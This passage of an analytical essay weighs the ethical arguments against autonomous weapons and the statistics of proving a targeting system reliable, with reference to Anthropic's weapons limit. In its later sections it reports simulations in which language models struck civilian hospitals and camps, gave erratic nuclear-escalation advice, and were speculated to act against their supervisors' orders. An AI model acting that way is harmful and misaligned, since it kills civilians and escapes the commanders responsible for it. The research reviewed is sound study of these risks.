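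Sparrow later changed his argument. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) makes part of the case for autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings, and bases its objection on respect. As Skerker and colleagues describe the objection, a just attack requires a relationship between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges whatever makes this particular human being a legitimate target. Sparrow thinks that if a machine selects the target, there is in a basic sense no one who decides whether that person lives or dies, and a perfect record would not change this. His critics answer that a machine without moral agency is a tool, and that it is hard to see how a tool could come between the person who launched it and the person it kills. A machine with moral agency, they argue, could itself acknowledge the target.

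### Human dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, spent much of his 2013 report for the United Nations on whether "lethal autonomous robots" could obey the law. He then supposed that they could, and that they would save lives on average, and asked whether it would still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human being has to take the decision to use lethal force, and has to bear the moral cost of each life lost.
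2. An autonomous weapon kills without any human being in that position.
3. So its use is wrong against anyone, enemy fighters included.

Heyns calls this an "overriding consideration", meaning that if it holds, no level of technical competence could justify the weapon. He supports premise 1 by pointing out that societies let machines make line calls in sport, which require only observation, but not court judgments, and that legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence.

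Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by way of human rights law:

1. Nobody may override a person's right to life without first considering whether the killing is legitimate.
2. That takes human judgment, which the law of war already presupposes when it requires attackers to spare civilians and to keep harm proportionate.
3. An automated process cannot supply human judgment.
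4. So nobody may give such a process the authority to start using lethal force.

Asaro, a philosopher who has also worked in AI, wants a person to decide whether the killing is legitimate "in each and every case". His definition of an autonomous weapon includes a computer anywhere in the world that receives images from a drone and directs a strike by a separate weapon. The ban would therefore cover a model running in a data centre as well as software on the munition.

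Both arguments have spread well beyond philosophy. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would dehumanise their targets through algorithms that "reduce people to data points". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that some parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have adopted Heyns's reasoning about dignity. Kahn (2022) calls the position "Prohibitionism" and grants that it starts from intuitive premises. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) mentions several critics who object to any appeal to dignity in this debate.

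Critics of the dignity argument most often compare autonomous weapons to weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew that shells a map reference does not know who is there and does not weigh any particular person's life. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the difference between such weapons and autonomous ones "illusory". Anyone who defends the dignity argument without condemning artillery has to explain how shelling people respects them in a way that attacking them with an autonomous weapon does not.

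Skerker and colleagues suggest that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can understand the value of a human life. On this view, a soldier cannot transfer this permission to attack to a machine, because the machine is unable to hold it. A gun crew uses its own permission, however little it knows about its targets, whereas a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon tries to hand the permission over to the weapon. Skerker and colleagues present the argument as an explanation of why people find robot killing grotesque. They leave aside how it applies to conscripts, who agreed to nothing, and do not say whether the objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save.

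Civilians also have dignity, and Skerker and colleagues argue that a weapon that killed fewer of them might for that reason be more respectful than a human army. Sparrow replies that some weapons are evil in themselves, regardless of whom they spare. His reply is hard to accept without more argument, because the usual examples, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while a bullet fired by a robot hurts no more than one fired by a soldier.

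Perfect performance, in either sense, does not affect the dignity argument, so the zero-error test easily classifies it as a values ground. Its weakness is premise 1, which Heyns and Asaro largely state as a conviction. A reader who does not share that conviction is likely to ask why a person's deliberation is worth more than the lives that a better machine would have saved.

### Moral judgment and the right reasons

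In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments that are easy to run together. One is about the quality of the machine's decisions:

1. Choosing whom to kill takes moral judgment.
2. No set of rules can capture moral judgment.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine cannot choose whom to kill as a good person would.

Premise 3 is less plausible than it once was, because machines have learned from examples to recognise faces, a task nobody can write down the rules for. A defender now also has to claim that machines cannot learn moral judgment from examples. Wood and Rebera (2026) make that claim about systems trained on data in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that no training could cover every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, so a targeting system may correctly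 identify an enemy as a lawful target but miss the reasons for sparing him. George Orwell, for example, wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers.

This objection applies even to a machine that never misidentifies anyone, because the man Orwell chose not to shoot was in fact an enemy soldier. It would not apply to a machine that showed restraint in the same cases as the best soldiers, so it is about performance, although on a task that no accuracy score measures. Wood and Rebera do not ask for a ban. They think that people of good character and judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems behave.

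The argument about reasons is meant to apply even when the machine chooses as well as a person would:

1. There is something wrong with killing in war unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs beliefs and desires, or at least the capacity to see something as a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill but has no such capacity.
4. So there is something wrong with deploying it, even if it chooses well.

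The intuition that machine targeting is wrong even if it works perfectly comes from human cases. A sociopathic soldier might kill only the people he ought to kill, even though moral reasons mean nothing to him. Most of us would be uneasy about him, and more uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited an army of such men.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise versions of this argument, note that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) concludes that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act well, and that only an ideal army would be better. The reply is that lacking bad motives is not the same as having a good one. That is true, but it does not show why the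 victim of a massacre should prefer the risk of a hateful soldier to a machine with no motives.

James Simpson (2024) considers this argument unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. One might also object that a machine's reasons matter no more than a missile's. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a missile, chooses its victim.

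Under this argument, there is a moral objection even to a perfect machine, but other benefits can outweigh it. The argument does not support an absolute ban, and it leaves open that using the machines might be justified if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. This complicates the zero-error test, because a developer who held this view would have a moral objection at any error rate but might still lift its restriction once the machine was good enough.

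### The just-war argument in the Anthropic case

The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit on 16 March, support Anthropic on a ground that the company does not share. Just-war theory, a long tradition of Christian and secular thought about when and how a war may be fought, sets conditions for conduct in battle. The brief applies them to autonomous weapons:

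1. A violent act in war is just only if a human being has made a particular judgment that the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal, and another that it respects the immunity of noncombatants.
2. These judgments take prudence, meaning practical wisdom about the case at hand, and not "mere pattern matching".
3. An autonomous weapon, by definition, acts without them.
4. So its use can never be just.

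A critic can ask when the human has to make the judgment. Heyns reported that some experts suggested commanders should assess proportionality and leave other parts of the task to the machine. A commander who sends a weapon into an uninhabited valley for one hour to destroy tanks has judged both the military value of the tanks and the danger to civilians. The brief does not discuss such a case, but its use of the word "particular" suggests that the judgment has to concern this act of killing and not a class of possible ones.

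That answer may also condemn ordinary artillery barrages. In an hour-long barrage, the commander also judges once, and shells then land on people whom nobody has considered individually. If the barrage can be just, "particular" must have a looser sense, which some autonomous weapons with narrow missions would satisfy. The conclusion that no autonomous weapon could be used justly seems too strong, although the argument has real force against a weapon that roams a city for days.

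The scholars write that they are not open to these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". They require a person to make the judgment, much as a defendant is entitled to a trial even if a machine could identify the guilty without error. They also raise some less specifically Catholic concerns, including that autonomous weapons speed up military decisions so much that people may have no time to take part.

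The scholars call their stance "more strident" than Anthropic's, which they attribute to the current limits of the technology. They agree with the company only that using today's systems would be highly imprudent. For contrast, they cite the driverless-car company Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. So even Anthropic's allies on principle regard its weapons limit as a reliability restriction. The brief's introduction is less clear, because it also attributes to Anthropic the fear that delegation "risks severing moral responsibility from human judgment".

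### Four hard cases

An anti-personnel landmine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone choosing that person. Sparrow counts this among the wrongs of mines, and Heyns, following Asaro, writes that the need for a human decision was one of the reasons for banning them. That historical claim is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same report Heyns links the 1997 ban to the duty not to use weapons with indiscriminate effects. The treaty also doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines, even though no one chooses their targets either.

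Suppose a clever mine killed only enemy soldiers. The objection about civilian deaths would no longer apply, but the dignity and just-war arguments would be unaffected. Under the argument about reasons, the clever mine oddly faces an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the clever one chooses its victims. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this result, though they think the civilians spared would count heavily in the clever mine's favour. Even so, it is awkward for a moral theory to raise a new objection to a mine that no longer kills children.

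A ship's gun that fires at missiles is much easier to justify. It kills nobody, so no one has to answer for a death, and a missile has no dignity to violate. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* supports curbs on lethal autonomous weapons but allows full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack only objects. The theologians cite the US Catholic bishops' view that human control is essential over "any weapon system", which taken literally would include the gun, but the theologians' own premises concern proportionate force and the safety of civilians. Whether the gun might mistake an airliner for a missile is a question of reliability. A developer that refuses even this use needs a reason other than the four arguments.

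The frightened soldier is Heyns's example. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once to stay alive. A robot could move closer and shoot only if the stranger shot first. Suppose that in this village the soldier would kill a farmer and the robot would not. The argument about reasons can favour the robot here, since it allows saved lives to outweigh the moral cost. Sparrow's argument gives little reason to object to the robot, because the robot has killed no one. Whether machines in general could obey the law of war better than people depends on evidence about their performance.

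If a human decision is an absolute condition of killing, Heyns and the theologians cannot weigh the farmer's life in this way and have to prefer sending the soldier, or nobody. Heyns's reason is that soldiers who are capable of depravity are also capable of grace and compassion, and that building machines to meet only the minimum standard would mean giving up hope of anything higher. Asaro would instead spend the research money on improving human decisions, perhaps with tools that help the soldier see who is there. That may often be the best policy, but it does not help if the choice is between this soldier and this robot, which is where the case for an absolute ban is weakest.

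Finally, suppose that a soldier and a machine would each lawfully kill the same enemy fighter, with the same kind of bullet at the same moment, so that accuracy is not at issue. Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the death seems easy to meet, because the commander can tell the family what an artillery officer could tell them, that he was an enemy soldier in an area under attack. Heyns, Asaro and the theologians hold that the machine's killing still wrongs the dead man. Skerker and colleagues designed their account of the soldiers' agreement for this case.

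The practical difference, if there is one, is probably that the soldier might have shown mercy and lowered his rifle, as Orwell did, while the machine would have fired. Many soldiers would have fired too, and a fighter given the choice might reasonably care more about his odds of survival than about who was deciding. But people do sometimes care who decides their fate even when the result is the same, and this is not obviously a mistake.

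### What the public thinks

Public opinion has a small legal role here. The Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that Heyns cites, prohibits weapons that run counter to the "dictates of public conscience". Sparrow also appealed to surveys showing public dislike of autonomous weapons, and Skerker and colleagues replied that such data needs critical assessment before anyone treats it as decisive.

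*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons separately from other attitudes. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study in January 2026, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study measured this opposition by agreement with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

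The opposition did not carry over to military AI in general. Across the six uses combined, each additional point of principled opposition on a seven-point scale went with a rating only 0.01 points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Seeing AI as beneficial to society mattered far more, with each point adding 0.45 to support, and hawkish views on military force added 0.17. For the fully autonomous lethal system alone, principled opposition did predict lower support, with a standardised effect of −0.17, against −0.02 for all six uses together. The researchers had not planned the analysis of that single system in advance.

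The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89 out of 7). The wording may have raised the ratings, since the question described a defensive system. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive system would have shown a stronger link with principled opposition.

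The three statements probably do not isolate objections of principle as well as the researchers hoped. Only the one containing "never" clearly rules out even a perfect machine. Someone who calls autonomous weapons morally unacceptable because they would kill civilians by mistake could agree with the other two, then drop the objection if the mistakes stopped. The study did not measure opposition that depends on results, so the number of respondents who objected for this kind of reason is unknown. Its findings do suggest that a company that refuses autonomous targeting but allows intelligence analysis and planning is drawing the line roughly where public unease begins.

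### What states have proposed

Heyns asked each government to halt the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until there was an international framework, not to ban them permanently. He also said that anyone who wanted to deploy them must show that a specific use should be allowed. A state could follow that advice and still decide whether to allow a use based on good evidence.

Governments have debated this question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one military power can block a ban that nearly all the others want. The Holy See takes the clearest position of principle. It has spoken against autonomous weapons since at least 2013 and, according to the theologians' brief, renewed its call for a moratorium in February 2026.

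In the draft articles they submitted to the talks in 2023, the United States and several allies, including Britain, Australia and Japan, instead based their prohibitions on the existing law of war, under which a weapon's legality depends mostly on what it does to civilians and whether its users can control its effects. Under a two-tier proposal with wider support, states would ban the autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. The UN General Assembly referred to this approach in a December 2024 resolution, which passed by 166 votes to 3.

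The ban in that proposal is closer to a reliability restriction than a values restriction, because a weapon could leave the banned tier by becoming accurate and predictable enough to comply with the law. Prohibiting a weapon that complied perfectly would require a separate ban on targeting people, such as the one the Red Cross has proposed.

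## What reliable enough means for choosing targets

Anthropic's limit on weapons would presumably end once some version of Claude became reliable enough, much like the ban in the two-tier proposal. Amodei has not said how reliable Claude would have to be, and until he does, nobody can show that he is right or wrong.

### A claim that evidence could refute

A developer's claim that a system is "not reliable enough" can be proved wrong once the developer specifies the details of a complete reliability-based restriction and an error rate. For example, a developer might say that its system mistakes more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks when searching open farmland in daylight, and that the highest acceptable rate is one in 10,000. A trial in those conditions could then show that the developer was wrong, or that an improved system had met the limit.

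A targeting system's error rate is hard to define because it depends on which errors are counted and whether they are counted per object or per strike. A system can miss a lawful target or flag something that is not one. It can also identify a tank correctly but fire while the crew is surrendering or a bus is passing. Tests on photographs of vehicles measure only identification errors. If a weapon scans hundreds of objects for every one it attacks, one error per 10,000 objects is far worse than one per 10,000 strikes.

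### When lawful targets are rare

Suppose a system searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets and the rest are cars, tractors and other civilian objects. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 95 targets and 99 civilian objects, so a weapon that struck every flagged object would be wrong about half the time.

The same system classified 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. A system that never flagged anything would also score 99%, because 99% of the objects are not targets.

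Finding more of the targets would barely help, because even if the system found all 100, it would still flag 99 other objects. Cutting the false flags to 0.1% helps much more, since the system then flags about 10 wrong objects and about 91% of its strikes are right. But that figure holds only if targets stay equally common. The table shows how much the results depend on the share of targets among the objects, which statisticians call the base rate. All four rows assume that the system finds 95% of the targets.

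| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | False-flag rate | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The base rate depends on where and when the system is used. A developer can measure how often its system misses tanks and how often it mistakes tractors for tanks, but it cannot tell a customer what share of strikes will be wrong without knowing where the customer will use it. This is a good reason for the Red Cross's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. A human analyst who properly checked all 194 flags in the first row could also reject most of the 99 mistakes, but one with automation bias would approve them.

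### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a tester has run *n* trials without a failure and wants to know how high *p* could still be. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

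If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. The landing system's maker might ask for several hundred approaches in fog, but even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is alarming for an airliner.

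Software that sorts pictures may get through 30,000 trials in minutes, but it is hard to find 30,000 independent pictures that resemble the war in question. A minute of drone video contains well over a thousand frames, but if they all show the same truck from the same angle, they amount to something closer to one trial. Testing whole missions, in which a system has to search, identify, check for civilians and decide whether to fire, would take 30,000 mock attacks, which nobody is going to stage.

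Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* presents this sort of arithmetic for the much lower failure rates that aircraft controls require. If a program may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and more than a million years with one copy.

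Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to find 23 faults to reach the required rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the same limit.

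No army expects its soldiers to make fewer than one mistake in a billion decisions, so this impossibility result does not carry over directly to weapons. A threshold of one in 10,000 is demanding, but testers could show that a system meets it for a narrow task. Developers replace frontier models often, though, and the 30,000 clean trials cover only the version tested, so each new version needs its own.

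### When test results stop applying

The formula assumes that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next. Butler and Finelli note that if it varies, testing takes even more trials. It varies a great deal in war, as a small experiment at TNO, a Dutch research institute, illustrates. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general image model to identify the type of military vehicle in 289 images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

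The TNO researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the video. A tester who had only the first and third would have promised a customer more than 80%. The sample is small and the researchers were not trying to build a good classifier, so the 45% is weak evidence of how a finished weapon would perform, and the drop matters more. Engineers can often list every state of a rule-based system and check each one, but the range of possible images is practically unlimited, so testers have to guess which conditions will matter, such as smoke, snow, camouflage or a half-hidden vehicle.

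Alblas and colleagues tried to automate some of this guesswork by having a second AI model sort test images into groups by their surroundings and describe what each group had in common. In a set of dog photographs, the method found disturbances the researchers had deliberately added. With military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method is ready to validate a system by itself.

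An enemy also chooses some of the conditions. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet, but someone who captures one weapon can experiment until he finds a paint pattern that hides a tank, or one that makes an ambulance look like a tank. A pattern that came up once in 10,000 trials may then be on every vehicle. Testers can find some weaknesses beforehand by hiring people to attack the system, but there is no formula for how many attackers must fail before the system is safe from the next one.

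Soldiers also fall for decoys, but rarely all for the same one, whereas every copy of a program has the same weakness. Suppose three systems examine each of the 10,000 objects in the first row of the table, and a weapon fires only if at least two of them flag it. If their errors were independent, the number of wrong flags would fall from 99 to about 3, and the number of targets found would rise from 95 to 99. If the three are copies of one model looking at the same image, they make the same mistakes, and the number of wrong flags stays at 99.

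Independent errors are difficult to achieve even when the systems are not copies. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Frontier models from rival companies are trained on overlapping data, so they probably share some errors too. Adding a second model as a check is sensible, but a developer should not multiply the two error rates and claim the result as the combined error rate.

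### What the systems tested so far can do

Anthropic says it has never tested Claude at choosing targets, and published tests of other frontier models at that task are hard to find. The closest evidence on recognising targets comes from specialised detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in an image and label it.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight families of detector on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. Its co-authors work at European research institutes and arms companies. The frames had never been public, so no detector could have learned from them. The best detector approached 30 out of 100 on average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, so the score does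 not mean that it found 30% of the targets.

The task was also much easier than choosing targets, because the detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, and a tank and a family car both counted as vehicles. All the detectors struggled with small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a capable system needs training on military data. Armed forces have such data, so their detectors are probably better than these.

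A targeting system can be compared properly with soldiers only when both have done the same task in the same conditions, as models and people did in one civilian test. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 500 vehicles that had each passed a front-facing and then a rear-facing camera in South Africa. The task was to pick the same vehicle out of at least three candidates in the later image. The best model was right 76.6% of the time when it saw a cropped picture of the vehicle. The 25 people who did the same task were right 92.2% of the time on the cropped pictures and 94% when they saw the whole scene. Every model that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning before answering scored higher with it, so the gap may well narrow.

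Simulated wars test a model's judgment about what to strike rather than its ability to recognize targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 such simulations. In each, one language model played all six invented nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. At least one nation struck a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of the runs with Llama 3.1, a third with GPT-4o and a sixth with Gemini 2.5.

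The failure rate here also depends on whether it is counted per run or per choice. A run contains up to 252 choices, and Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9. If every nation used all its actions, that is about 1.4% and 0.4% of choices. A commander might tolerate those rates when delegating one decision but would not when delegating a campaign. The models did not misidentify the targets, since the list named them plainly, with entries such as a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. A test of image recognition would therefore have missed this failure. All three models are now old, and their results should not stand in for those of current models.

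More recent simulations show how much a model's recommendations can vary. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a milder option in others.

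The scenarios have no correct answers, and no experts answered them for comparison, so the study measures unpredictability, not error. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never did. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be more consistent, but this would need to be measured.

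In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models' judgment and found an effect similar to that of the Ukrainian videos. Three frontier models led rival states through simulated nuclear crises, and Payne scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median score was 175 when the crisis was open-ended and 900 when it had a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended crises would have described it as cautious. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions.

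*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found a tendency to escalate in five models in 2024 and in 12 newer ones in 2025, and infers from them that a model might launch attacks against the intentions of the government supervising it. The experiments do not quite support that inference, because the researchers had told the models to act as national decision-makers, so there was no supervisor to disobey. Taking an action that nobody asked for is a different failure from choosing a bad one, and testing for it requires giving the model clear orders and the means to exceed them. Anthropic warned the Department about this kind of failure when it said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

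### Better than a soldier, or good enough

A measured error rate must be compared with some standard. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposes comparing it with the error rate of trained people doing the same task in the same conditions, called the human baseline. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he granted that a machine would never behave perfectly in battle, but argued that one could eventually behave better than soldiers do and that this would save civilians.

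Arkin gives six reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It may have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from more sources before firing. It does not feel fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and they might commit fewer if they knew it.

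The evidence about people comes mostly from a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought they owed civilians dignity and respect. These figures are disturbing, but they do not measure how often a trained soldier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, so a developer cannot use them as a human baseline for targeting.

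The six reasons also fit the robots Arkin had in mind better than they fit a frontier model. Those robots would apply explicit rules derived from the law of war, whereas a language model learns from a huge amount of human writing. GPT-5.2 does not fear deadlines in any sense Arkin would recognise, yet a deadline changed its choices drastically. If a model remembers an earlier ambush and therefore treats the next similar radar track as more threatening, it is an open question whether it is drawing on experience or showing scenario fulfilment.

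"Better than soldiers" is also ambiguous when there are two kinds of error. Suppose a soldier searching the 10,000 objects would strike 80 of the 100 targets and 50 civilian objects. The first system in the table strikes 95 targets and 99 civilian objects, so it is better at hitting targets but more dangerous to civilians. It fails Arkin's condition that the machine obey the law of war better than people do without performing worse on the mission.

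A machine that made fewer mistakes than people could still do more harm in total. If it made half as many wrongful strikes per mission but was so cheap that its army flew four times as many missions, civilians would suffer twice as many wrongful strikes. A developer that compares its machine with people also has to say which people it means. A frightened conscript sets a lower bar than an experienced pilot with time to look, and a soldier using a good advisory tool may set a higher bar than either. Amodei's baseline is the judgment that professional troops show every day, which is about as high as a human baseline goes.

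The alternative is an absolute standard, which a weapon has to meet however well soldiers perform. Arkin also accepts a standard of this kind. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) states that existing law forbids using such systems until they can distinguish civilians adequately and keep harm proportionate. Arkin also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium, and expected robots to outperform people "not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations.

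The two standards conflict only when soldiers fall below the absolute one. A strict reader of the law would then forbid a machine that also falls below it, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the troops it would replace. Arkin answers that if a machine really did better, there might be a moral duty to use it. That seems right if the only choice is between those troops and that machine. The case for the machine is weaker if better training or a better advisory tool would bring the troops up to standard. In either case, someone has to measure how often the troops make mistakes, which armies rarely do in public.

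### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Choosing a threshold may require an ethical judgment as well as a technical one. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make ethical judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

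The 95% in the testing arithmetic is a choice of this kind. To be 99% confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 46,000 trials without an error, compared with 30,000 for 95% confidence. There is no statistical way to decide which confidence level is right, or how to weigh the two kinds of error. An army may think mostly of its own soldiers, who die when a system misses a target, while a developer thinks of the civilians who die when it flags the wrong one. They could agree on every measured error rate and still disagree about whether the system was reliable enough.

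Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether to act on it. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the scientist makes the same judgment one step earlier. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

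For weapons, the objection seems partly right. Anthropic could report that a system had wrongly flagged, say, 12 of 40,000 civilian vehicles in stated conditions, and leave the Department to decide whether that error rate was acceptable. Anthropic would still have chosen which conditions to test and how to classify doubtful cases, such as a civilian truck carrying ammunition. These are real judgments, but much smaller than the decision to use the weapon.

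Rudner's argument shows that no reliability-based restriction is purely technical. Such a restriction still differs from a values-based one because some machine could meet the threshold, but the difference can vanish in practice. If a developer insisted on proof of fewer than one wrong strike in a billion, its restriction would be reliability-based by definition, but no testing programme could ever lift it, so the customer would face a permanent ban. A threshold means most when testers could show that a system had met it, and when the developer sets it before seeing the results.

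### Systems that may be unfit by kind

Some critics argue that no error rate would be good enough for certain systems. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes this case against language-model agents that armed forces use for battle management or for data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Such an agent takes a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps, calls on tools, remembers what has happened and continues until it reaches the goal. The Department's January AI strategy proposes using agents of some sort "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

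In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an AI agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent compares the camera feeds and finds a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. By then it has decided which sensors to use, which reports to trust, when the evidence is sufficient and whether to ask a person. Davidovic argues that such choices largely explain why a force strikes one target and not another, so an officer who approves the strike afterwards contributes little to the decision. Similarly, if the police withhold a suspect's alibi from a prosecutor, their omission explains the wrongful prosecution, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

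Davidovic argues that human supervision would not solve this, because an agent makes too many choices too quickly for a person to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the first. Human judgment during design and testing is not enough either, because an agent that sets its own intermediate goals and revises them from memory can end up far from anything the developer or commander intended.

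More accuracy would not answer this argument, since the abilities that make the agent useful also take the judgment away from people. But the argument is not quite values-based, because Davidovic's reasons for wanting human judgment include safety as well as responsibility and human dignity. Someone who wants it only for safety should withdraw the objection to an agent that proved safer without it. The argument from the prosecutor is also open to doubt, because commanders have always relied on evidence that their intelligence staff selected, and few people would say that the commanders' own judgment therefore counted for nothing. Davidovic could reply that the staff were also exercising human judgment, so the chain always included some.

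Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and instead asks for new testing methods, safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and a limit on how far human judgment may be from the result. The engineer Mary Cummings, whom Davidovic cites, goes further, proposing in the title of a 2025 paper to prohibit generative AI "in any Form of Weapon Control".

Agents are hard to test for a related reason. A tank classifier takes one kind of input, whereas an agent takes text, images and its own memory, so it may act differently in two situations that look identical to the tester. A developer could make the trials informative again by clearing the memory and narrowing the inputs. That would make the agent easier to certify but leave it with little advantage over a purpose-built classifier.

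Davidovic draws the line in a different place from Anthropic. Davidovic is most troubled by the use of AI to analyse intelligence and help plan operations, which Anthropic allows Claude to do. Davidovic is less worried about the image-recognition software on a one-way attack drone, because people can still do something effective about its safety.

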